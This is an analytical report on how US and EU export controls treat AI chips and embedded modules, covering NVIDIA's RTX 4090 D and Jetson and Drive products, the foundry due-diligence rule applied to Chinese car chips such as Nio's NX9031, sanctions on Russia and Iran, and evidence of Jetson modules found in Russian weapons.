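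NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 D for China in December 2023, after the new thresholds covered the ordinary 4090. The 4090 D has fewer active cores, and its performance score is about 2 per cent below the limit. NVIDIA could in principle have used NAC to export the faster card, so its decision to make a slower one suggests it did not want a mass-market product to depend on BIS's approval.

A buyer can put either RTX 4090 Ds or ordinary RTX 4090s in a server, but the two servers are treated differently because the 4090 D is 11 per cent slower. Eight 4090 Ds have a combined score of about 37,700, more than twice that of an H100, yet the server is not in 4A090 because each chip is exempt. A server containing ordinary 4090s is in 4A090, and if its builder markets it for data centres, the wording of licence exceptions NAC and ACA appears to exclude it.

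Unlike the older note, the November 2026 rule takes into account how a data centre uses its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that listed chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 2,300 RTX 4090s. The requirement can also apply after delivery, if a data centre with listed chips takes on such customers.

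However, the rule covers only items already listed in 3A090, 4A090 or the related entries. About 2,550 RTX 4090 Ds or 2,900 Jetson Thor modules would also provide 12 million TPP, but the rule would not cover a data centre built entirely from either. Nobody would choose Thor modules for this while better hardware was available, but the 4090 D is more realistic.

### A car chip that passes 4,800

A car chip that scored 5,000 would fall under 3A090.a, and its maker could no longer rely on the exemption. If the chip were marketed only for cars, it could still use NAC for China and ACA for most other places, while a data-centre chip with the same score could use neither.

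A supplier to five Chinese carmakers would have to file at least five notices, and BIS could object to any of them. If it did, the supplier would need a licence. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 might apply, since 5,000 is far below its ceiling of 21,000, but its conditions are poorly suited to cars. The Federal Register (2026) text requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other countries, which makes little sense for a chip built into a vehicle.

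The effects would reach beyond China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries where listed chips needed a licence before November 2026. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Thailand and Brazil have large car industries, so a chip maker would have to check whether sales to factories there needed a licence, when those factories could previously buy its products freely.

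A maker could avoid this by limiting the chip to 4,799, as NVIDIA in effect did with the 4090 D, or by using two smaller chips. The threshold would then change the car computer's design without reducing its total computing power.

### The arguments over the test

The case for the test starts from the purpose of the export controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised them in 2023, it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. It also said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. On that view, the danger comes mainly from large collections of chips used to train powerful models, so there is little reason to restrict a computer that steers a delivery robot.

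Dropping the test would have a considerable commercial cost, because it would bring every RTX 4070 Ti and Thor module, and many of the products containing them, under the licensing system. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that overly broad controls would exclude basic American products and leave the market to foreign competitors, including Chinese ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and wanted to keep its own as focused as possible. The worry is plausible for car chips, since Horizon's Journey 6P may already score higher than Drive Thor.

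Treating chips for cars and robots differently also has some support from researchers who favour much tighter oversight of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose security hardware that would let a chip prove to other countries how its owner has used it. They think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and that small amounts of computing outside the system would probably not stop the agreement from governing the most powerful models. But they also say stockpiles of exempt chips could be a way round it, so they would want the thresholds monitored and renegotiated.

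Critics can point to the L4 and the 4070 Ti, which use the same silicon but get opposite treatment because of how NVIDIA markets them. The usual reply is that marketing is a reasonable guide to use, because data-centre customers want plenty of memory, manufacturer support and cards that fit their racks, and a company can hardly sell to them in large numbers without advertising. The 4,800 limit also caps the speed of any single chip that gets through. This reply works for customers who can buy any card they like, but it is much weaker for the Chinese companies the controls are aimed at. They cannot get the better data-centre cards, so they have every reason to put up with the inconvenience of gaming hardware.

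Another objection, that the test ignores battlefield use, is correct, but abolishing the test would do little about the modules that investigators have found in Russian weapons. Thor would join the list, but every Orin module would stay off it because they all score below the lowest threshold, 1,600. To catch the Orin NX, BIS would have to cut that threshold to below 628, which would also catch entry-level gaming cards such as the RTX 4060. The objection is really to using computing speed to measure military risk, so it applies to the thresholds as much as to the note.

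## Chinese automotive chips made by foreign factories

Nio, a Chinese maker of electric cars, designs its own driver-assistance chip but, like most chip designers, pays a foundry to make it. A foundry is a company that makes chips to its customers' designs, and the leading ones are TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. When a foreign foundry makes a chip for a Chinese company, sending the finished chip back to that company may require an American export licence.

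The foreign direct product rule brings these foundries' advanced chips under US law. BIS licenses the chips' shipment rather than their manufacture, but a foundry has no reason to make chips it can't deliver. Since January 2025, a due-diligence rule has required foundries to presume that their advanced chips are for data centres.

### Why BIS stopped taking designers at their word

A foundry knows how it makes a chip, but not necessarily how fast the chip will run. Under guidance from October 2023, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked, very fast memory in most large AI accelerators. In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. NVIDIA's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors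 and no HBM, yet it falls under 3A090.a.

Packaging left another gap, because a foundry makes bare silicon dies and a separate company often packages and tests them. A customer could order a die that looked harmless and then have a packaging company build it into a product above the thresholds. Some contracts also barred the foundry from examining the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

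BIS said it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The best-known case came to light in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights reportedly found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC is barred from supplying Huawei. Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, had apparently placed the order. It denied any dealings with Huawei.

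BIS therefore based the rule on two things that are easier to check, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. The foundry always knows the process, and it can establish the number of transistors with the packaging company.

### How the rule works

Foundries had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025. It covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, if the foundry makes them on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old, so the rule covers many phone, television and car chips. It does not cover a car chip made at 28 nanometres with ordinary flat (planar) transistors.

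Before shipping a covered chip, a foundry or packaging company must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption matters most for car chips, because it removes the exemption that Jetson Thor relies on. A foundry can't avoid the presumption by pointing out that the customer makes cars. But anyone else who ships the chip classifies it in the usual way.

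A foundry can overcome the presumption by relying on a designer that BIS treats as "approved" or "authorised". BIS has vetted the approved designers, and its list of them began with 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tesla. If one of them states in a data sheet that a chip's score and density keep it out of 3A090.a, the foundry may accept that statement. Authorised designers get the same treatment without vetting, but they must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must give the foundry information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. BIS excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China from both groups, on the grounds that they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

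The rule also let foundries overcome the presumption with an attested transistor count, and until November 2026 this worked for Chinese designs too. Either the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies did. Whoever packaged the chip had to attest that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year.

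The company estimates the number of transistors on each advanced logic die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This can overstate the true number, so in close cases the company may use design software instead. It then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package. At 120 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 24 billion transistors and passes, but a package with two of these dies counts as 48 billion and fails.

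In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected a table that had applied the worldwide licence requirement to everything in 3A090 except 3A090.a, when BIS had meant 3A090.a itself. It did not correct another apparent mistake, a sentence in the note under which foundries are to presume that a chip is in 3A090.a if its transistor count is below 30 billion. The preamble to the January rule makes clear that BIS meant above 30 billion.

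After 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and could then have kept authorised status for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global (2026) that this kept the status quo for designers in allied countries. Others took it as a sign that BIS had fallen behind with the work.

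### Nio's chip under the rule

Nio says its Shenji NX9031 is made on a 5-nanometre process and has more than 50 billion transistors, which are the two figures needed to apply the rule. The chip uses ordinary low-power memory, not HBM.

The process is well within the rule's scope, so the presumption applies. Nio is headquartered in Shanghai, so it cannot be an approved or authorised designer. A foundry or an approved packaging company could have counted the transistors, but the count would have been far over the 30 billion limit, and also over the 40 billion limit planned for 2029. The foundry must therefore treat the NX9031 as a 3A090.a data-centre chip and get a licence before sending it to China. Licence exception NAC appears to be unavailable, as it is for any data-centre chip in 3A090.a.

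The chip may not be fast enough to justify this treatment. Nio has said that one NX9031 matches four of the industry's flagship car chips. If Nio meant NVIDIA's Orin X, which NVIDIA rates at 254 TOPS, the NX9031 would be rated at about 1,000 TOPS. If that is a sparse 8-bit figure, like NVIDIA's, the score is about 4,060, which would leave a car chip exempt under the ordinary rules. If it is a dense figure, the score is about 8,100, which would put the chip on the list. The foundry isn't allowed to rely on Nio's data sheet, so it can't use the lower score even if that score is right.

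NVIDIA's Drive Thor has a score of about 4,000, and the foundry can accept that figure because NVIDIA is an approved designer. A Chinese carmaker may therefore find it easier to import an American chip than to have its own similarly fast chip made by a foreign foundry.

Nio has sold cars with the NX9031 since 2025, so it has evidently been receiving the chips. How the foundry cleared those shipments is not public. It may have a licence, or it may have delivered a large stock before the rule applied. A savings clause in the January rule may also cover the chips. It spares items that BIS had exempted, during the previous year, from restrictions imposed by individual notice.

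The carmaker XPeng and the chip suppliers Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame Technologies are also headquartered in China, so none of them can be an approved or authorised designer. It is also not publicly known whether foundries hold licences to ship to any of them.

### The November 2026 change

BIS closed both transistor-counting routes to Chinese designers on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review, the change applies if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, another country BIS already treated as a risk, or one of the five newly controlled countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore. The table shows the effect on Chinese designs without HBM.

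| Chip | From 31 January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, flat transistors | outside the rule | outside the rule |
| 7 nm, 20 billion transistors | foundry or approved packager could attest to the count | presumed to be in 3A090.a |
| 7 nm, 37 billion transistors | presumed to be in 3A090.a, but could have passed from 2029 | presumed to be in 3A090.a |
| Nio NX9031: 5 nm, over 50 billion | presumed to be in 3A090.a | presumed to be in 3A090.a |

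The change therefore has little effect on Nio's largest chip but a large effect on smaller ones. Horizon's Journey 3, a driver-assistance chip from 2020, uses a 16-nanometre process and is rated at 5 TOPS. If that is an 8-bit figure, its score is 40, a fortieth of the lowest 3A090 threshold. A foundry that still makes it must now presume it is an advanced data-centre chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, describes the target as Chinese companies that order through shell companies in third countries. It also reports fears that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging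 companies.

The new rule also requires a licence for certain 3A090.a chips, whatever their destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement for this, but BIS has now rescinded that requirement, so the new provision probably fills the gap. It affects designers well beyond China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't be authorised either, and expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

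### Held shipments

The original rule seems to have affected packaging first. In February 2025, Chinese trade media reported that TSMC was withholding chips made at 16 nanometres and below from Chinese designers unless an approved company packaged them, and that some designers had to move their packaging work.

The November rule had broader effects. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC paused several shipments while it checked whether they complied, and that designers outside China were also affected. Nikkei's source mentioned autonomous-driving chips, but the article names no car-chip company. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, based on a Financial Times report, adds that TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers they were pausing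 deliveries while they applied for licences.

TSMC has not confirmed any of this. It declined to comment on its communications with customers and said it would comply with the new rules, according to Soha's *Mỹ áp quy định xuất khẩu mới*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that it is not known how many shipments are on hold or for how long.

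Tom's Hardware presents the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips as new, but it dates from January 2025. The article also says that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM isn't enough for a foundry to clear a chip. That is now true for chips from Chinese designers, because BIS no longer allows them to be cleared by transistor count. But it shouldn't be true for everyone, and the article may be following the sentence in the note that states the limit backwards.

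An industry insider told the Financial Times that the US would probably grant licences for phone chips, but that the process could delay production considerably. Decisions on car chips are harder to predict. The January 2026 policy kept a presumption of denial for 3A090 chips shipped to China from third countries, but BIS wrote it with AI accelerators in mind and may well be more lenient with car chips.

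A designer could instead use a Chinese foundry. But the largest, SMIC, is short of capacity, and moving a chip to another foundry's process usually means redesigning much of the chip and then repeating the safety tests that carmakers require. The reports on the November holds don't mention any car-chip designer doing this.

### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the American chip industry, accepted the need for controls but asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that these chips are unlikely to be useful for training AI, which it considered the main concern. The exemption would almost certainly cover Journey 3. It would matter far more now than when the association proposed it, because at that time small Chinese chips could still pass based on their transistor count.

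Designers often share a wafer to make prototypes cheaply, with a few hundred dies for each design. The association also asked BIS to exempt these wafers and the foundries' own test chips, and not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the foundry produce an even surface. It pointed out that a packaging company has to attest to the transistor count before the foundry sends it the die, when the company can only rely on the plans for the finished product.

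BIS had argued in the January preamble that most designers could continue without a licence, because Taiwan and the allied countries supply the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It expected only 375 additional licence applications a year, but it assumed that Chinese designers could still use the counting routes.

Transistor counts are also a rough guide to AI performance. A driver-assistance chip spends many of its transistors on general-purpose processor cores, camera processing and safety circuits, so the count makes it look faster at AI than it is. The count makes a chip that does little except AI arithmetic look slower than it is. If NVIDIA scaled the L4 down to just under 30 billion transistors at the same density, it would pass the count but still score slightly over 1,600 and belong in 3A090.a. That is a reasonable argument for tightening the 30-billion limit for Chinese designers,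 but a much weaker one for ignoring the count, particularly since BIS wrote in 2025 that a foundry that packages a chip knows definitively whether it exceeds the limit. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

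## Rules that apply whatever the chip's speed: destination, buyer and use

The Jetson Orin NX has a performance score of 628, far below every threshold for AI chips. An American company can send one to a university in Munich without a licence, but sending one to a shop in Moscow is illegal. Reports that call Jetson modules "not export-controlled" are right only about the AI chip thresholds.

Tom's Hardware attributes that description to NVIDIA, but the company statement it quotes is more careful. In it, NVIDIA promises to act against any customer who violates US export controls, which implies that some controls apply.

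### How NVIDIA classifies Jetson and Drive products

NVIDIA staff have given export classifications for several products on the company's developer forum. They classified the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, an older module for factory machines, as 5A992.c (*Jetson ECCN codes*) and gave the Jetson Nano kit the same code (*Jetson Nano Export Controls*). They classified the Drive AGX Xavier and Drive AGX Orin kits, which are meant for car developers, as EAR99, the catch-all class (*ECCN for Drive AGX*).

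NVIDIA's own compliance guides contradict the EAR99 answer for Orin. NVIDIA (2023) puts the Drive AGX Orin kit in 4A994.l, and NVIDIA (2025) does the same for the Drive AGX Thor kit. Arrow, a large American distributor, still lists current Jetson products under 5A992.c, both in *900-13767-0000-001*, its page for the 16-gigabyte Orin NX, and in *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*.

| Product | ECCN | Customs code |
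|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 5A992.c | 8471.50 |
| Jetson AGX Thor kit | 5A992.c | 8471.50 |
| Drive AGX Orin kit | 4A994.l | 8471.50 |
| Drive AGX Thor kit | 4A994.l | 8471.50 |

The code 5A992.c covers mass-market products that contain encryption, whether or not they run AI. A Jetson, for instance, can use encryption to protect stored data. Many phones and laptops have the same code. Paragraph 4A994.l covers computers containing a chip that passes the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p. BIS created 4A994.l in October 2022, so the forum's answer about Drive Orin may be out of date.

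Both codes are on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, so products under them don't need a licence just because they are going to Germany, Japan or China. The State Department's rules for weapons don't cover the modules, according to the forum thread *AGX Xavier and Orin Export Information*.

Relying on these answers does not protect an exporter. NVIDIA provides them "AS IS" on *Export Regulations*, its page for looking up classifications, and leaves legal compliance to the user.

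### Russia and Belarus

The eCFR's current *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* requires a licence for every item that is subject to the regulations and has an ECCN. A Jetson sent to either country therefore needs a licence, whoever the buyer is and whatever the use.

In April 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added 5A992 to the products that needed a licence for military users in Russia. Ordinary Russian buyers could still get a Jetson without one until 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That day, the Bureau's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) extended the licence requirement to every ECCN in Categories 3 to 9, which include both the Jetson and the Drive codes. The Bureau did the same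 for Belarus in March.

Older Jetson modules that investigators find in weapons, such as the TX2, could have reached Russia legally before 2022. The Orin NX has shipped only since 2023, so no Orin NX can have entered Russia under the old rules.

Products without an ECCN can need a licence too, because the regulations also list industrial goods by customs code. BakerHostetler's *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023) describes how BIS extended that list in May 2023 to every six-digit code in certain chapters of the tariff, including chapter 84, which covers computers. A Drive kit would therefore need a licence for Russia even if the forum's EAR99 answer were correct.

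A narrow exclusion for 5A992.c products covers civilian buyers in Russia or Belarus that are wholly owned subsidiaries of American or certain allied companies, joint ventures between such companies, or allied embassies. A few licence exceptions also remain, such as those for journalists' equipment and travellers' baggage. Otherwise, BIS's policy is to deny licence applications, although it considers some case by case, such as those for humanitarian needs or flight safety.

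The rule on exports to Russia also covers modules made abroad. The 8-gigabyte Orin NX comes from China, according to the distributor element14, so American jurisdiction over a module that never passes through the United States will usually depend on the foreign direct product rule. One version of that rule covers goods bound for Russia. A stricter version covers certain listed military and procurement companies wherever they are, and BIS denies all license applications under it.

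However, neither version applies to exports from countries, such as Germany, that have promised substantially similar controls. Local law is the main control on those exports.

A direct shipment from the United States to Russia can violate export controls even if the seller knows nothing about the buyer's plans. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) notes that an unauthorised export can be a strict-liability violation, which means BIS can fine a seller for an honest mistake. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

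### The customs codes that modules travel under

A customs officer in Istanbul or Almaty is unlikely to see an American ECCN on a shipment, because customs declarations use the Harmonized System (HS), six-digit product codes that nearly all countries share. BIS, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom together drew up the Common High Priority List, which identifies 50 of these codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons programmes.

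The list is mainly a tool for spotting suspicious shipments. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) describes it as helping exporters with due diligence and customs agencies in countries that do not want to become transit routes. Its codes come from goods found in Russian systems such as the Kalibr cruise missile and the Orlan-10 drone. Exporting anything on the list to Russia or Belarus also requires an American licence, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023), but that requirement comes from the export regulations, not the list.

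The list has four tiers. Tier 1 contains the goods of greatest concern, including bare processors (code 8542.31). Shapiro's *Flagged HTS Codes Tier 1 4 E5 and Russia* puts 8471.50, the code for an Orin NX module, in Tier 3, and the air-freight company Turkish Cargo specifies Tier 3.A. An Orin chip therefore drops from Tier 1 to Tier 3 when a factory solders it to a board with memory, even though a drone builder would much rather have the finished module.

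The tier affects how closely sellers check their customers. JD Supra reports that BIS has published best practices for the nine highest-priority codes, with a sample form on which customers certify their identity and how they will use the goods. Those nine are evidently the four Tier 1 codes and five Tier 2 codes, so they exclude 8471.50.

Similar modules can also have different codes. Arrow lists the older Jetson Xavier NX under 8473.30, a code for computer parts that is not among the 50. A module inside a finished camera or drone would normally take that product's code. Code 8471.50 also covers many ordinary computers, so its trade statistics are a poor measure of trade in Jetsons.

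### The European ban and the no-re-export clause

European law has the same apparent contradiction as American law. element14 marks the Orin NX "NLR", for "no licence required", under the EU's general controls on dual-use goods. But the separate sanctions regulation for Russia, Regulation 833/2014, bans the sale of goods on the common high priority list to anyone in Russia or for use there, directly or through another country.

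The regulation protects sellers who make honest mistakes more than American law does. A seller is not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would break the ban. But a seller who did no due diligence will struggle to use that defence.

Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of the regulation has also required a no-re-export clause. When a European company sells goods on the common high priority list to most countries outside the EU, its contract must forbid the customer from re-exporting them to Russia or for use in Russia, and must provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty. The exceptions are a small group of partner countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

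A Dutch distributor selling Orin NX modules to a company in Shenzhen must therefore include the clause, but one selling them to a company in Osaka does not have to. The clause is weak because a contract binds only the people who sign it. If the Shenzhen company sells the modules to a local trader without passing on the condition, the distributor has a claim against its own customer but usually none against the trader. The distributor must tell the authorities if it learns of a breach, but it may never find out that the modules were resold.

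Partly for that reason, the EU added a further duty at the end of 2024. Companies selling these goods must now assess the risk that the goods will end up in Russia, and have procedures to reduce it. They must also make sure that the foreign companies they control do the same.

### Iran and drone parts

The rules for Iran are simpler, because almost nothing can legally be exported there from the United States. The Treasury Department administers a comprehensive embargo, and BIS has its own licence requirements, according to the eCFR's *Embargoes and Other Special Controls*. Iran is also one of the few countries to which anti-terrorism controls apply, so a 5A992.c module would need a licence in any case.

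American law was harder to apply to foreign-made parts. After Ukraine recovered Iranian-designed drones containing Western electronics, BIS introduced a foreign direct product rule for Iran in 2023, with a list of drone-related customs codes. A 2024 copy of the list in CustomsMobile's *HTS-6 codes* covers items from aircraft engine parts to machine tools, and includes 8471.50, the code for computer processing units. A small computer made in an Asian factory can therefore fall under American law if it is going to Iran, even if it never enters the United States. The EU has separately banned sales of listed drone components to Iran since July 2023.

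### Military users in China

Exporters do not generally need a US licence to send a Jetson to China. The main restriction on military buyers is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. An exporter needs a licence if they know that a listed product is intended, even partly, for a military end use in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua or Venezuela. They also need one to supply a military end user from any of those countries, wherever that user is located.

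Military end use includes putting the product into a weapon and using it to develop, produce or maintain one. Military end users include the armed forces and private companies whose work is intended to support military end uses. Before 2020, the rule covered only military end uses in China. BIS added Chinese military end users because of what it called China's widespread civil-military integration. A seller now has to look at the buyer's whole business, not only the product the buyer says it is making.

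In the rule, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) makes this point about another rule with the same definition. A seller can't avoid "knowledge" by deliberately not asking.

The rule applies only to products listed in a supplement to the regulations. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, it covers everything in 5A992 and 3A991, including every Jetson in 5A992.c, however slow. But it covers 4A994 computers only if their adjusted peak performance, measured in 64-bit arithmetic, exceeds 0.5 weighted teraflops.

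If Drive Thor's GPU performs about 8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, like the Jetson version, it probably manages about 0.13 trillion at 64 bits. The chip's processor cores might add 0.6 trillion. The formula multiplies the speed of ordinary processors by 0.3, which gives a rough total of 0.2 to compare with the limit. A Drive AGX Thor kit, with a performance score of about 4,000, therefore seems to be outside the rule, while a $249 Jetson Orin Nano kit is presumably inside it.

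The difference in classification comes from the encryption code, not from any judgement about military value. NVIDIA's guide to the Drive Thor kit lists an Israeli encryption licence, so that kit evidently contains encryption too, and BIS might classify it differently if asked.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence for any product subject to the regulations, even an EAR99 product, if the exporter knows it is for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries.

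The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also relied on the military end-use rule when relaxing other controls. In August 2026, it raised the flight endurance at which its national security controls on drones apply from 30 minutes to three hours, but it kept the military end-use controls on drones that fall below the new threshold. An American drone that contains a Jetson and can fly for an hour is now easier to sell abroad, but the seller still needs a license to sell it to a Chinese military buyer.

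### The Entity List and its affiliates

Other restrictions depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List contains foreign companies, institutes and people that need a licence to receive American goods. Ropes & Gray's *U.S. Export Controls* (2025) explains that for many of them, licence applications face a policy of denial for every product subject to the regulations, though some entries are narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out these controls alongside the rules on military use.

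BIS also keeps a Military End-User List, which includes Chinese organisations such as the Academy of Aerospace Solid Propulsion Technology. An institute that is not on the list can still be a military end user, and the seller has to work out whether it is.

Historically, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, even those it wholly owned, and this is a well-known weakness. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which covers any company in which listed parties, alone or together, own at least 50 per cent. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

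If the rule takes effect, a seller of €685 modules will have to find out who owns its customers. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* warns that not knowing the owner would not be a complete defence, though it might reduce the penalty. For now, a listed parent is a reason to investigate a company but does not automatically bring it under the same restrictions.

### One module, four buyers

Suppose an American distributor has a 16-gigabyte Orin NX in a warehouse in Texas, and four customers want to buy it.

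| Buyer | Is a US licence necessary? | When is the distributor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| German university | No | If it knows the module will go on to a forbidden buyer or use |
| Chinese robot maker | No, if the company is unlisted and does no military work | If it knows of a military use or user |
| Chinese military institute | Yes, and BIS will usually refuse | Without any knowledge if the institute is on the Entity List; otherwise if it knows the institute is military |
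| Russian trader | Yes, and BIS will usually refuse | Without any knowledge of the trader's plans |

The German university can use the module in research for the German army, because the military end-use rule does not cover Germany. That use might still break a seller's own terms. *N-VIDIA Jetson Orin NX AI Development Module*, a product page from the Chinese electronics seller Waveshare, prohibits military use everywhere, as well as sales to Russia, Belarus, Iran and companies on the Entity List. If a researcher later takes the module to a partner at a Chinese military university, the researcher, rather than the distributor, may need an American licence for the journey.

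The Chinese robot maker is the hardest customer to judge. Most such companies make vacuum cleaners or warehouse robots, and the distributor can sell to them freely. But if the distributor learns that the company also supplies armed robots to the Chinese army, the company may be a military end user. The distributor would then need a licence even for modules going into vacuum cleaners. It should also ask questions if the company orders far more modules than it could put in its robots. If the seller were Dutch instead of American, its contract would also need the no-re-export clause.

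A shop in Shenzhen may be able to sell the Chinese military institute a Chinese-made Orin NX lawfully, even though the same sale from Texas would be unlawful. The module has not come from the United States, and the military end-use rule has no foreign direct product rule of its own to bring it under American law. The shop might still need a licence if the module contained enough American parts that are controlled for China, or if the institute's Entity List entry extended to foreign-made goods.

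The module's origin matters much less for the Russian trader. The shop in Shenzhen would probably need an American licence to send it to Moscow, because America's foreign direct product rule for Russia covers anything on the control list. A Dutch seller could not sell it to the trader at all. The trader's best chance is to order through a company in a third country and not mention Russia. That company breaks American law when it sends the module on to Moscow, but the distributor in Texas generally does so only if it knew the module was going there or was aware of a high probability that it was.

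## What has been found in Russian drones and missiles

Since 2023, Ukrainian investigators have reported NVIDIA Jetson modules in at least five types of Russian weapon, from a small battlefield drone to a new cruise missile. The evidence that the modules were present is mostly good, but there is much weaker evidence about what they did. The Molniya, a cheap drone, is the only type for which the investigators say they have read software that shows what the weapon was trained to attack.

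### Following a target and choosing one

An embedded AI module can help a drone navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which keeps the drone on course when the enemy jams satellite signals. It can also help with terminal guidance, which is steering in the last part of the flight. In the common form, called operator-confirmed guidance, a person watching the drone's video picks a target, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the radio link fails in the final seconds. In self-selecting guidance, the software searches for the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise and picks one without a person's approval.

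Until 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that an operator had already chosen. Following a chosen target and selecting one without an operator both need a camera and a computer that can recognise objects quickly, so the same Jetson could do either. The difference is in the software, so finding the module in a weapon doesn't show which kind of guidance it had.

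People still choose where a weapon that selects its own targets goes and what it looks for, but how much they leave to the software varies a lot. A drone could fly to a particular petrol station and pick out a fuel tank there. Or it could fly in a given direction and look for the first warehouse, an example that the Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov gives in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

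### Grading the evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence behind the Russian cases. Some help show whether a module was in the weapon, and others help show what the module did there. Evidence that is strong on one question is often weak on the other.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed part with legible markings | The model, and sometimes when a factory made it | Says little about function, and readers have to trust the finder about where it came from |
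| Part seen by outside reporters | The same, with a witness from outside the armed forces | Officials usually choose what reporters see |
| Recovered software | Which objects the system could recognise and what it did next | Outsiders rarely get to read the code |
| Official statement alone | What the investigating government believes | Nobody else can check it |
| Inference from behaviour or missing parts | Whether an operator could have been steering | Several explanations usually fit |

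Many of the photographs come from War & Sanctions, a website run by Ukrainian military intelligence. Its *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons in June 2025, and Kyiv Post reported a total of more than 5,200 in 2026. The site's stated purpose is to disrupt Russia's supply of foreign parts, so it also publishes recommendations for how governments and manufacturers should stop that supply.

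The entries are short. A typical one, War & Sanctions' *Barrage munition with artificial intelligence V2U* (2025), covers a Chinese battery. It includes a photograph, the markings, the manufacturer and its home country, a publication date, and a request for information about the part's origin or supply chain. It leaves out where the drone came down, who took it apart and how many similar drones had the same battery. An entry for a Jetson is therefore good evidence that at least one weapon contained a Jetson, but it doesn't show how common they are.

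Ukraine also gives partner governments more information than it publishes. In July 2026 its sanctions commissioner said Ukraine had given them hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026).

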